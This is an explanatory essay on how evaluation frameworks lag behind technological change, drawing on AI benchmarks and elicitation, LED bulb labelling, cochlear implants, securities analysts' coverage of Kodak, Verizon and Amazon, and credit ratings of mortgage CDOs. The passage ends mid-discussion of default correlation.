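# How AI capability evaluation lags behind changes in the technology

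## What it means for an evaluation framework to lag

People who judge a technology can rarely measure what they care about. An investor wants to know what a company will earn in ten years, and a regulator wants to know whether a machine is dangerous. Both have to rely on something easier to measure, such as a financial ratio or a test score. An evaluation framework is the set of measures, categories and assumptions that an assessor uses to make such judgments. Framework lag occurs when assessors keep using a framework after the technology has changed in a way that breaks one of its assumptions.

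Light bulbs are a familiar example. For decades, American shoppers chose bulbs by the wattage on the front of the pack. Watts measure how much energy a bulb uses, and lumens measure how bright it is. Wattage was a proxy for brightness, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for what the assessor wants to know. It worked because most bulbs made light by heating a filament, so more watts meant more light. Then compact fluorescent and LED bulbs arrived. A traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and an LED bulb gives the same on about 9 watts. A shopper who applied the old ratio to that LED bulb would expect about 120 lumens, 15% of its actual brightness.

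Here, a paradigm shift means a change in how a technology works that alters what its outputs look like or where its capability comes from. The move from filaments to LEDs was one. A shop that arranged its bulbs by wattage would put a 9-watt LED among the night lights, even though it is about as bright as a 60-watt filament bulb. Moving it next to the 60-watt bulbs would be a reclassification, which changes the measures and comparisons that apply to the bulb but not the bulb itself.

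The correction took a while. In 2010, after Congress told it to re-examine the labels, the FTC announced that lumens would take the prominent place on the front of the pack. It then postponed the change from July 2011 to January 2012 to give manufacturers more time. Wattage moved to the back. It was still a correct measure of energy use, but it had become a bad proxy for light.

### From single-task systems to agents

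AI has gone through several shifts of this kind in quick succession. Developers used to train a separate system for each task, such as translation or image labelling, on data for that task. Many of these systems were replaced by general language models, which are trained on a great deal of text and can be directed to different tasks with a written prompt. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, sorts what followed into eras. The early general models only continued a pattern, so testers had to put three to eight or more worked examples into the prompt. The chat models of 2022 and 2023 could answer a question without examples. From 2024 developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their capability comes from inference compute, the computation done when a model is used. The current era is that of agents,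 which take many steps with tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, to complete a task.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that testing has not kept pace with the technology. In their view, most tests are still designed for a static component that takes one input and returns one output, which a grader can mark right or wrong. An agent that completes a job on one run and ruins it on the next may have a respectable average score and still be useless to its owner.

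These shifts also made the result depend far more on how the tester sets up the test. This set-up, called elicitation, includes the prompts, tools, software and computing budget used to draw out what a model can do. The most extreme figures Lambert cites come from a single environment in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of interactive puzzles. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools and manages its context, and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. A harness built for one puzzle can contain much of its builders' own insight, so the 97-point gap is not good evidence of the usual difference. But more ordinary adjustments also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, time limits three to five times longer raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 6 to 15 points.

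A statement that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the elicitation. Without it, *Frontier Lag* (2026) says, the statement is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Even generous testing only partly settles what a model cannot do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger computing budgets and repeated attempts, but used only one simple kind of harness, and presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

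### Why a score can rank systems wrongly

Suppose that a system's score S is the sum of two parts:

S = Q + R

Q is the system's true quality. R is whatever the system gains by resembling the technology for which people designed the test. It might gain by wording its answers the way older systems did, or because the tester's prompt format happens to suit it. Among systems of the same kind R is roughly constant, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two of them, and the ranking holds. Between an old system and a new one it does not cancel:

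S(new) − S(old) = [Q(new) − Q(old)] − [R(old) − R(new)]

The better new system scores lower whenever it gains less in quality than it loses in resemblance. The numbers below are invented.

| System | Technology | True quality (Q) | Resemblance (R) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| B | old | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| C | new | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| D | new | 75 | 2 | 77 |

The score correctly puts B 4 points ahead of A. C is 6 points better than B but loses 8 points in resemblance, so it scores 2 points lower than B. D is 11 points better than B but scores only 3 points higher. An evaluator who compared only B and D would see a correct ranking, conclude that the test still worked, and miss nearly three quarters of the improvement.

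R can also be larger for the new technology. If a test uses fluent prose as a sign of accuracy, and a new kind of system is fluent whether or not it is accurate, the test will overrate the system's accuracy.

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examined whether R varies in machine translation. For each system, the paper estimated a function that converts an automatic score into the expected human rating. Ranking systems by average score assumes that this function is the same for all of them. If one system's function is higher than another's by a constant C, their expected human ratings differ by C even when their automatic scores are identical.

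XCOMET, the automatic metric that agreed best with human judges in a 2023 competition, was tested on 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems, with 1,177 human-rated passages for each. The human ratings are penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better. Although XCOMET's overall agreement with human judges was high, a score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the system people rated best and −10.2 for the one they rated worst. The metric also swapped the top two systems and ranked the worst 12th instead of 15th.

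Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way for every group that takes it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody can claim this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when developers have fine-tuned the models on different data. For example, a model strong in law can have a higher average than another model but be much worse at chemistry. The paper still accepts leaderboards as a way to compare models, which is fair for comparing performance on that set of questions. But without measurement invariance, even the ranking may not show which model is better at the underlying skill.

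### Four failures

Automatic scores for translations, summaries and images have all produced wrong rankings, the failure the arithmetic describes. Three other kinds of failure can occur without any difference in R.

One form of lag is saturation, when the best systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark can no longer separate them. The practical maximum is often below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. Lambert puts the usual ceiling at 90 to 95%. Near that ceiling, large and trivial advances produce similar scores. El Filali and Bedar cite a rule of thumb from Ofir Press, the creator of a widely used programming benchmark, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test. He considers a test useless if they already score 80% at launch.

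A category can also trigger the wrong rule. A landlord who wants a dark courtyard might ban bulbs above 60 watts. A 60-watt LED as efficient as the one in the FTC's example would give more than 5,000 lumens, yet the ban would allow it. Every measurement is accurate, but the landlord set the limit when wattage and brightness went together, so in this case the rule is too lenient.

The last failure occurs when a reader takes a sound result about a superseded model, which is still true of that model, as a description of what AI can do now. *Frontier Lag* treats weak elicitation as part of the same problem. A model that fails with a bare prompt often succeeds with tools and better software. Reports of the earlier failure can persist in the academic literature because publication takes time and researchers do not always have access to newer models or report which set-up they used.

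### Telling lag from ordinary error

A list of bad forecasts about new technology is weak evidence that an evaluation framework lags, because all evaluation is sometimes wrong. If a framework lags, its errors should appear where the technology has changed. This can be tested by comparing the same assessors' errors on the old and new technology, over the same period if possible. A metric that is 8 points too low for everything is poor, but it isn't lagging. New technology is also harder to judge, but that alone should produce errors in both directions, whereas a broken assumption should push most of them the same way. If the assessors later replace the assumption, the errors should shrink.

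The metric XCOMET misjudges some systems more than others, but this is not evidence of lag. Von Däniken and colleagues found that it underrated the two best systems, by 0.8 and 0.5 points on the human scale, and overrated the three worst by about 1.5 to 2.0. These errors follow the systems' quality more than their technology. The calculation compares every system against one conversion from metric scores to human ratings, pooled across all the systems. With any imperfect metric, a pooled conversion pulls good systems down towards the average and bad ones up. GPT-4, a general model prompted with five examples, was one of the two underrated systems, but XCOMET underrated the other one more. The result is still good evidence that R varies from system to system.

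The test is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to know Q. Exam designers face the same problem when they check for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability in different groups find a question unequally hard. The check works only if they can first match the groups on ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which compares versions of AI benchmarks in different languages, does not use the classical check because the language of the test shifts the models' overall performance, leaving no clean way to tell which groups are equally able. A convincing case of lag needs evidence of quality from outside the framework, such as direct comparisons of the outputs by human judges or a later event that settled the matter.

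### Cochlear implants and the origin of the idea

Much of this thinking goes back to research on how engineers and scientists come to believe in their own designs. *A Socio-Cognitive Model of Technology Evolution* (Garud and Rappa, 1994) examines the cochlear implant, a device that restores some hearing by electrically stimulating the auditory nerve from inside the inner ear. Single-channel implants, which sent the whole sound signal along one path, competed with multichannel implants, which divided it among several. The multichannel electrodes went much deeper into the cochlea, which raised safety questions.

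The two camps also disagreed about what counted as success, and each used tests that suited the device it was building. Early single-channel users could detect speech and everyday noises, and many became better at lip-reading, but without seeing the speaker they recognised single words at close to chance. The device was worth implanting if the goal was awareness of sound, but it had failed if the goal was to understand speech.

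Garud and Rappa describe a loop between what researchers believe is feasible, the devices they build, and the routines they use to evaluate those devices. For example, a researcher who doubts that any implant can restore speech might build a simple device and test whether patients notice a doorbell. If they do, the success strengthens the belief that led her to choose the test. Once this has happened, according to the study's abstract, a rival camp's claims end up "appearing as noise to those who employ different routines". Skills also reinforce the loop, according to the AcaWiki summary of the article, because a group that has become good at one design commits itself further to it.

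Settling the dispute required a common set of tests, which was slow to come. Garud and Ahlstrom, in *Technology assessment* (1997), date the first pleas for comparative testing to an international conference in 1973. Fifteen years later, Tyler, Abbas and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of five different cochlear implant designs* (1988) that they had given the same tests to 54 adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak. Fifteen wore one of two single-channel devices and 39 wore one of three multichannel devices, all for at least nine months. Most multichannel users could understand some speech from sound alone. They also got more help with lip-reading and recognised more environmental sounds, so the multichannel designs did better even on the measures the single-channel camp favoured. The groups were small and patients were not randomly assigned to devices, but larger trials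 reviewed in the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Cochlear Implants* also found multichannel designs better for such adults.

The measure used by supporters of the single-channel design would have ranked the two designs correctly if they had applied it to both. They were misled because their standard of success was low enough for their own device to meet, and because there was no shared comparison. This case is also less clear-cut than the light bulb, because the two technologies developed at the same time and were judged by the people building them. Even an independent assessor can inherit a test from people who were defending their own device.

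## Stock analysts judging Kodak, telephone companies and Amazon

Unlike the developers of cochlear implants, securities analysts judge other people's work. They also write down and date their judgments, so researchers can see what they noticed and when.

The analysts in these studies work for brokerages, which make money when investors trade shares. Each analyst usually covers a single industry. They forecast a company's profits, estimate what its shares will be worth (the price target), and recommend that clients buy, hold or sell. Credit-rating agencies, by contrast, judge whether a borrower will repay. Analysts' most important clients are institutions such as mutual funds, which pool and invest many people's savings.

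Being right about share prices is only part of an analyst's job. An analyst's standing and pay depend partly on an annual ranking in the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which surveys these clients. *Securities Analysts as Frame-Makers* (Beunza and Garud, 2005) reproduces the magazine's 2001 survey of what clients valued. (Garud also co-wrote the cochlear implant study.) Of eight qualities, clients ranked industry knowledge first, written reports second, stock selection fifth and earnings forecasts sixth. Clients may reasonably want the analysis and prefer to make their own decisions about the shares, but this preference means that a run of bad forecasts puts less pressure on an analyst to change methods than an outsider might expect.

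Millo and Spence (2023) start from the puzzle that researchers have long criticised analysts as biased and inaccurate yet regard them as influential. Companies heed analysts because a bad rating can push down the share price, and because analysts question executives directly when a company reports its results. In *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, the management researchers Benner and Ranganathan studied photography, telephone and newspaper companies facing new technology between 2000 and 2007, using food companies as a comparison. Worse ratings in one year preceded lower capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as networks and equipment) in the next, and the link was stronger where the technology was changing. The study compares each company with itself over time and adjusts for revenue, earnings and debt, but a worsening outlook could still explain both the lower ratings and the lower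 spending.

Companies that kept spending despite bad ratings were more likely to announce share buybacks, which tend to raise the share price. Some executives also argued with analysts. When an analyst asked about Verizon's rising investment in October 2004, its chief executive, Ivan Seidenberg, replied that "our Company cannot be afraid of you".

### Kodak's film and digital cameras

Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975 and still lost its dominant position when photographers gave up film. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) reports that the usual accounts blame inertia inside the company. Some accounts, including *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* in MIT Sloan Management Review, reject the idea that Kodak's managers simply failed to foresee the shift to digital photography.

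Mary Benner's 2010 study, *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change*, looked for outside pressure on established companies by comparing analysts' reactions when a company extended its old technology with their reactions when it adopted the new one. Benner, then at the Wharton School, read and coded analysts' reports on two industries. The figures in the table come from *Securities Analysts' Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), a summary by INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal in which the study appeared.

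| | Photography | Telephony |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Kodak, Polaroid | Verizon, Qwest, SBC, BellSouth |
| Period | 1990 to 2001 | 2002 to 2005 |
| Brokerages | 5 | 2 |
| Reports | 814 | 420 |
| Pages | 8,166 | 3,298 |
| Mentions of plans that extended the old technology | APS, 144; Photo CD, 38 (1990 to 1996) | Applications to sell long-distance calls, nearly 800 |
| Mentions of products that used the new technology | DCS 100, none (1990 to 1996) | Analysts ignored the main internet telephone products |

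Photo CD and APS were hybrids. A Photo CD held digital copies of pictures taken on film. APS, the Advanced Photo System, used a new film cartridge that could also record information about each picture. The DCS 100, which Kodak announced in 1991, needed no film. Analysts at Morgan Stanley, Prudential, Smith Barney, Paine Webber and Credit Suisse First Boston mentioned APS 144 times in seven years and never mentioned the DCS 100. They consistently praised the hybrids and criticized Kodak's or Polaroid's digital cameras when they wrote about them.

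A search of the news database LexisNexis found 493 articles about Kodak's new digital products from the same seven years, so analysts could easily have found out about them. But the difference between 493 articles and zero mentions of the DCS 100 in analysts' reports is weak evidence of how much attention the camera deserved. The search covered all of Kodak's digital products in a whole database of publications, whereas the zero is for one camera in the reports of five firms. Journalists also have more reason than analysts to write about something new that makes no money.

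APS did make money. A Kodak marketing director told the Rochester Business Journal (1997) that the company had sold an estimated 4 to 5 million APS cameras in 1996 at an average price of $125, or $500 million to $625 million before any film. Analysts credited the system with much of Kodak's better-than-expected performance that year. The DCS 100, by contrast, was a bulky professional camera with a separate storage unit, which PetaPixel's *Kodak DCS* calls a "monstrous and intimidating beast". An analyst who knew all about it could still have sensibly left it out of a valuation.

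Analysts had less excuse for leaving out what digital cameras might do to film. Anyone who valued Kodak on its film profits was assuming that people would keep buying film, whether or not Kodak's own digital cameras sold. The threat was distant in the early 1990s, and distant profits count for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth 39 cents today. That justified giving the threat less weight, but not ignoring it. Yet *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities*, an earlier paper by Benner on the same two industries, found that analysts' reports mostly did not mention the new technologies themselves. In the 2010 study, analysts covering photography began to acknowledge digital technology's importance only in 2001, the year Polaroid declared bankruptcy. Until then, whenever they upgraded Kodak to "buy" or "strong buy", they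 cited film.

Benner adds that analysts' optimism about film-based products "was not generally associated with successful outcomes". Of the photography evidence, this comes closest to showing that analysts were wrong rather than uninterested. Counting mentions measures analysts' attention, not their errors, and even a comparison of forecasts with results would prove little with only two companies.

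### Telephone companies and internet calls

Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP), which carries calls as data over the internet, threatened the Baby Bells, the regional companies that owned most of the copper telephone lines in the United States. A start-up called Vonage brought it to market in 2002. Benner read Morgan Stanley's and Deutsche Bank's reports on four of these regional companies until SBC merged with AT&T in 2005. The analysts ignored Qwest's OneFlex, Verizon's VoiceWing and SBC's U-verse, although the press ran hundreds of articles about such products. The analysts mentioned applications for permission to sell long-distance calls almost twice per report.

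The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required those applications. A Bell company needed approval before it could sell long-distance service to its local customers. Each approval opened an existing market whose size an analyst could look up, whereas nobody knew how many people would want internet calls or what they would pay. Benner suggests two similar explanations. In uncertain periods, analysts may keep their old approach until the new technology affects profits, or they may find the new strategies too hard to value with their existing models.

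The timing of the product launches also exaggerates the contrast. *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies* (Benner and Ranganathan, 2013) dates the launches of OneFlex and VoiceWing to June and July 2004, more than halfway through the period, and the first trial of U-verse to February 2006, after the period had ended. Analysts therefore had much less time to mention these products than the raw counts suggest.

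The two brokerages also knew about VoIP. In July 2003 Morgan Stanley predicted in a report on the cable company Comcast that Comcast could offer VoIP across its whole network within two years. In a report on the telephone company SBC that same month, the bank said it was "not yet convinced that consumers will demand" telephone, internet and television in one package. The bank was willing to discuss VoIP's prospects when a cable company was adopting it.

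### One product, two verdicts

Broadband allowed cable companies to sell telephone calls and telephone companies to sell television. Both began to bundle these services with internet access, a package known as the triple play. Benner and Ranganathan followed five telephone companies and four cable companies from early 2001 to mid-2008 to see whether analysts judged similar strategies similarly.

Analysts rated cable companies slightly better than telephone companies. On a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (sell), the averages were 2.31 for cable and 2.65 for telephone, both between "buy" and "hold". The written comments differed more. In September 2005 Morgan Stanley called the capabilities of FiOS, Verizon's new fibre-optic network, "second to none", but it objected to the cost and wrote that it might think better of the shares if Verizon pulled back. A month later it accepted higher short-term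 spending from Comcast because it expected the company's plans to bring stronger growth as well.

Benner and Ranganathan trace the difference to the companies' shareholders. Some funds look for growth. They buy shares in companies they expect to become much bigger and accept low profits in the meantime. Others look for income, meaning steady profits and dividends. Benner and Ranganathan scored each fund from 1 (most interested in income) to 5 (most interested in growth) and averaged the scores of the funds that owned each company. At the outset, the cable companies' owners scored 0.77 points higher than the telephone companies' owners. A company whose owners scored one point higher had an analyst rating 0.27 to 0.36 points better, depending on the statistical model, after allowing for factors such as size, debt, share price and patents. Analysts also reacted better to increases in capital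 expenditure when the owners wanted growth.

On this account, the analysts were serving their readers. If most people who read about Verizon own it for the dividend, an analyst has good reason to object when Verizon spends the money on fibre, even if the measures she uses no longer suit the company.

However, the paper's results leave most of the gap unexplained. In the model that compares the two industries directly, cable companies were rated 0.68 points better than telephone companies with similar finances. Adding shareholders' preferences to the model reduced the gap only to 0.58. One possible explanation for the rest is the "telephone company" label. In *The incumbent discount*, Benner (2007) argued that an established company's share price falls more the further a new technology forces it from its identity on the stock market.

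Another possibility is that the telephone companies faced a harder task. The products were similar, but a cable company could add calls to a network that already carried television and internet data, whereas Verizon was laying new fibre to people's homes. Benner and Ranganathan reply that the telephone companies were, if anything, more capable. They had more customers and far more patents in the relevant fields. Verizon, for example, had 224 patents and Comcast had 3. But patent counts don't measure the cost of laying fibre. If analysts were reacting to that cost, they could reasonably reach different verdicts on similar products.

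Investors reacted in much the same way as analysts. Telephone companies' shares fell by an average of 2.25% relative to the market over roughly a week around 17 announcements about their new services. Cable companies' shares rose by 2.09% around 18 announcements, although the evidence for this rise is statistically weaker. This agreement between investors and analysts doesn't show who was right, because investors read analysts' reports and analysts write for investors.

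Over time, growth funds bought into the telephone companies, income funds bought into cable, and the gap between their ratings narrowed. In February 2008 Deutsche Bank recommended buying Qwest. Qwest had announced it would spend $200 million on fibre, and many of the shareholders who only wanted a dividend had sold. The bank now counted their departure in the company's favour, because it gave the managers more freedom to plan for the long term.

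By then, according to press reports the paper cites, Verizon had become a serious threat to Comcast. That is some evidence that analysts had been too pessimistic about the telephone companies, but it does not show that FiOS earned back its cost. The sample is also very small, with only nine companies, three of which (SBC, AT&T and BellSouth) merged into one during the study.

### How the telephone analysts changed their measures

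Organisation researchers use the term evaluative schema for the metrics and logic that analysts share when they judge firms. Analysts judged telephone companies by an income schema, in which a good company turns steady revenue into cash and returns it to shareholders. Benner and Ranganathan's 2017 study, *Measuring Up?*, used analysts' reports and transcripts of earnings calls to track this schema over time.

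An invented example shows why the choice of schema matters. Suppose a telephone company has free cash flow (cash left over after running costs and investment) of $1 billion a year, and an income-minded analyst values it at 12 times that amount, or $12 billion. One year the company spends an extra $250 million on fibre, which cuts free cash flow to $750 million. At the same multiple, the company's value falls by $3 billion to $9 billion, because the analyst has treated one year's spending as permanent and left out anything the fibre might earn.

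A growth-minded analyst might value the company at twice the sales she expects in three years' time. If she expects the fibre to bring in $400 million of new sales, she adds $800 million to her valuation, whatever the fibre cost to build. Real analysts can adjust for unusual spending, but unless they do, the first measure is biased against investment and this one is biased towards it.

At first, analysts pressed the companies to reverse changes that looked bad on the income measures, as reports in the 2013 paper show. In April 2005, Deutsche Bank listed the effect of BellSouth's video business on margins and capital expenditure among its concerns. In several reports between October 2005 and January 2006, Morgan Stanley wrote that it could become more positive about Verizon if the company cut back FiOS and focused on generating cash.

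The income schema then weakened because the companies' performance declined on the traditional measures and managers began to justify their new strategies with growth measures. Seidenberg did this early on, in his 2004 answer to the analysts, when he also told them that Verizon must not be afraid of "reaching for growth opportunities". This was a year before Morgan Stanley complained about FiOS, so managers had been making the case for growth for some time before analysts accepted it.

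The analysts eventually came to view the investments they had opposed more favourably and the income strategies they had supported less favourably. They even applied the growth logic to a company that was not making growth-oriented changes. A separate analysis of the wording showed that both the reports and the earnings calls shifted towards "growth" words.

The analysts had corrected one error, but the last part of the change looks like a new error. They seem to have swapped one default set of measures for another. If they had learned that different companies need different measures, they would have kept the income measures for a company that was still run for income. It also matters where the new measures came from, because managers had an obvious interest in any measure that made their spending look good. The decline on the old measures was evidence that the traditional telephone business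 was in trouble, but not that fibre would be profitable.

### Bookseller or internet company

Amazon started selling books online in 1995 and went public in 1997. Analysts disagreed almost immediately about which category it belonged to. Between 1998 and 2000, 51 analysts at 39 banks wrote 310 reports on the company. Beunza and Garud focused on the most prominent of them, Henry Blodget, and compared his reports with those of the critics who disagreed with him most sharply.

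On 16 December 1998 Blodget, then at CIBC Oppenheimer, raised his price target for Amazon from $150 to $400. He pointed out that orders on the day after Thanksgiving had quadrupled from the year before. Within hours Jonathan Cohen of Merrill Lynch valued the shares at $50 and advised investors to sell. Beunza and Garud found no sign that either man had information the other lacked. The two analysts used broadly equivalent formulas but started from different ideas of what Amazon was.

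| | Blodget | Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Internet company | Bookseller |
| Closest comparison | Dell | Barnes & Noble |
| Main measure | Revenue growth | Profits and losses |
| Sales forecast for 2000 (made in autumn 1998) | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Expected operating margin | 12% | 10% |
| Price target in December 1998 | $400 | $50 |

The category mattered most for the sales forecast. Cohen saw bookselling as a competitive, low-margin business and didn't expect the internet to change that. In September he had pointed out that the stock market valued Amazon more than twice as highly as Barnes & Noble, a profitable company with over 1,000 shops and far larger sales. Blodget thought Amazon's business was helping customers decide what to buy and then delivering it, so it could move on to toys, software or anything else, and the size of the book trade didn't limit its sales. To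 estimate its future profit margin, he looked for a mature company with a similar business and chose the computer maker Dell because it also sold directly to customers.

Beunza and Garud attribute the difference between $400 and $50 to these forecasts, but the arithmetic doesn't get that far. Sales of $2.5 billion at a 12% margin give an operating profit of $300 million, and sales of $0.8 billion at 10% give $80 million. Blodget's profit is 3.75 times Cohen's, while his price target is eight times as high. The rest must come from how much each analyst thought Amazon's future sales or profits were worth. Blodget reached his target by roughly averaging three calculations:

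- 15 times his official forecast of sales in 2000, by then $1.5 billion, gave $380 a share.
- 10 times a more aggressive sales forecast of $3 billion gave $500.
- An aggressive forecast of $10 in earnings per share in five years, discounted at 20% a year, gave $300.

The multiple of 15 was the one at which Amazon's shares already traded. If investors were paying too much, the target would be too high as well. The third calculation also depends on a high multiple. Discounting $10 at 20% for five years leaves about $4, so a value of $300 implies that investors would pay about 75 times earnings.

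Amazon's shares passed $400 within three weeks. *Institutional Investor* ranked Blodget third among internet analysts in 1999 and first in 2000. By June 1999 he was writing for Merrill Lynch, whose analyst had contradicted him. But the price rise was weak evidence for his valuation, because his prediction made news and may itself have persuaded people to buy.

In spring 1999 Amazon announced that its losses for the year would be larger than expected. The financial weekly *Barron's* took this as proof that the shares were badly overpriced and suggested a value of $10 to $25. Blodget replied that Amazon was "investing money, not losing it" and would be worth less if it cut back to show a quick profit. Telephone analysts later resisted much the same argument from Verizon. It can be a good argument, but it makes any loss compatible with success. Blodget's version was testable because he predicted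 that Amazon would begin reporting profits in spring 2001, after losing more than $300 million in total.

Technology shares crashed in April 2000. In June Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, again treated Amazon as an ordinary retailer and warned that it could run out of money within a year. Blodget compared it to America Online, an internet company that had survived its own difficulties. In late July Amazon's revenue fell short of Blodget's forecast, and the next day six analysts downgraded the shares.

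Beunza and Garud call this delay "asynchronous confrontation." A framework based on claims about the future can survive bad results until those claims can be tested. Suria's information had been available well before June 2000, but by that month investors had waited long enough to demand profits.

Amazon's shares fell below $6 in autumn 2001. Two stock splits in 1999 had turned each December 1998 share into six, so this was equivalent to less than $36 when the original targets were set. That was below even Cohen's $50 target, and anyone who had bought at $400 had lost more than 90%. Yet Amazon did not run out of money, and its sales in 2000 were about $2.8 billion. Blodget's autumn 1998 sales forecast had been slightly too low, and Cohen's had been less than a third of the actual figure. Calling Amazon an internet company led to a much better forecast of its sales but, for anyone who held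 the shares through the crash, a disastrous estimate of their value.

Blodget may not have believed everything he wrote. New York's attorney general found emails in which he privately criticised companies he was recommending to the public. Beunza and Garud reply that the emails date from November 2000 or later and concern companies other than Amazon. They suggest that an analyst can get stuck with a framework even without a conflict of interest, because the "Amazon bull" would lose credibility by changing categories every month. Their study can't separate the two explanations. They chose the case because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how often a change of category has such large effects.

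Analysts quickly invented a category for Amazon but took years to change the one they used for Verizon. Benner and Beunza (2023), in *The Influence of Analysts on Innovation*, argue that the age of the company and the age of the framework both matter. Analysts look for a new framework when a young company does something unfamiliar, insists that it is unlike established firms, and has a share price that ordinary measures can't explain. Once such companies start to make predictable profits, analysts converge on one framework and then apply it to other companies, including established ones that are trying to change. The theory draws on the Amazon and telephone studies, so those cases aren't an independent test of it.

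In these cases, companies helped choose the measures by which analysts judged them. Verizon's managers talked about growth. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, promoted the comparison with technology companies before analysts took it up. Benner and Beunza add the more recent example of Uber, whose chief executive presented it as a technology company rather than a transport company.

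## Credit-rating agencies and repackaged mortgage debt

The rating agencies S&P and Fitch grade debts by how likely the borrower is to default, or miss payments. AAA is their safest grade, and BBB is near the bottom of what investors call investment grade. Moody's, the third big agency, grades by expected loss and spells its grades differently. Many buyers must follow rules based on these grades. In one survey, 74% of American fund managers had to keep to a minimum rating. Regulators also let banks hold less capital against highly rated debt.

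In the 2000s the agencies gave AAA ratings to a new type of repackaged mortgage debt that later lost more than half its value. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, traced how this happened, using documents and 87 interviews, 29 of them conducted before the crisis began in summer 2007. He argues that this debt combined two older products, that each agency had a separate group for each product, and that neither group's method suited the combination.

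### From mortgages to AAA securities

Suppose a lender sets up a separate company to buy $1 billion of its mortgages. The company raises the money by selling asset-backed securities (ABSs) to investors, whom it pays out of the homeowners' monthly payments. It divides the securities into tranches, layers that take losses in a fixed order. If homeowners default, investors in the lowest tranche lose money first, and those in the top tranche lose nothing until every tranche below is wiped out, so lower tranches pay more interest.

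A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same with other debts. The first CDOs, in the late 1980s, held corporate bonds. Later ones, which MacKenzie calls ABS CDOs, held tranches of ABSs. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) gives typical proportions for an ABS made of subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) and for a CDO that buys the BBB tranches of such ABSs.

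| Rating of tranche | Subprime mortgage ABS | CDO made of BBB tranches |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 81% | 76% |
| AA | 11% | 8% |
| A | 4% | 6% |
| BBB | 3% | 6% |
| Lower or unrated | 1% | 4% |

On these proportions, $1 billion of mortgages produces only $30 million of BBB securities. But a bank that collected $1 billion of BBB securities, from more than 30 such deals, could repackage them and sell $760 million of the new securities as AAA. The bank kept most of the difference between the high interest on the securities it bought and the low interest on those it sold.

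Whether those AAA ratings made sense depended on default correlation, the tendency of debts to default together. Two debts that each have a 10% chance of default will both default 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always default together. A large pool of mediocre debts can support a big AAA tranche only if the debts rarely default together.

### Two groups, two methods

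The agencies' ABS groups never quantified correlation. S&P rated a tranche AAA if it judged that the tranche would survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. That might mean 10% of mortgages defaulting in a good pool and 40% in a risky subprime pool. The method was crude, but it accounted for correlation implicitly, because many people lost their homes at the same time in the Depression. The agencies also penalised pools concentrated in one region, so lenders spread their pools across the country.

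Most investors in mortgage securities paid little attention to default. The US government had backed the early securities, so the main risk was that homeowners would repay early when interest rates fell, leaving investors to reinvest at lower rates. When private subprime securities arrived without a government guarantee, buyers of the top tranches still judged them by early repayment. By that measure subprime looked better than ordinary mortgages, because subprime borrowers' repayments depended less on interest rates. Investors even paid extra for loans made without checking the borrower's income, because these borrowers repaid early less often, although they were more likely to default. This is a fairly clear case of framework lag, since the measure still tracked early repayment accurately but favoured the more dangerous loans.

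The agencies' CDO groups developed their methods on corporate debt. They took each company's default probability from its existing rating and estimated how much lenders would recover after a default. They also needed a figure for the correlation between companies. S&P's CDO Evaluator software, released in November 2001, set this at 0.3 for two companies in the same industry. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, S&P chose 0.3 partly because it gave results similar to those of the agency's older rules.

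When ABS CDOs appeared, all three agencies gave them to their CDO groups. These groups took the ABS groups' ratings as given, as they did with the bond department's corporate ratings, and ran the ABSs through the corporate model. This saved a great deal of work. It also meant that the model treated a slice of several thousand mortgages as if it were a company's bond.

S&P set the correlation between two asset-backed securities (ABSs) of the same type at 0.3. It had tried to estimate the figure from data, but one interviewee said ABS defaults were too rare to give a stable estimate. Moody's arrived at a similar number, starting from 0.22 for subprime mortgage securities and typically adding 0.1 if two of them dated from the same period. Fitch seems to have used 0.55, but its model ran year by year in a way that weakened the effect of the correlation, and by 2006 Fitch was rating only about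 15% of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

At the time, a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious. S&P estimated an average correlation of 0.06 from losses in pairs of American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002. Those years included a mild recession but no national fall in house prices, so the data gave little indication of what would happen in one. Even Mark Adelson, an analyst at Nomura who warned in 2003 that raters were understating correlation, gave 0.25 to 0.4 as examples of high values.

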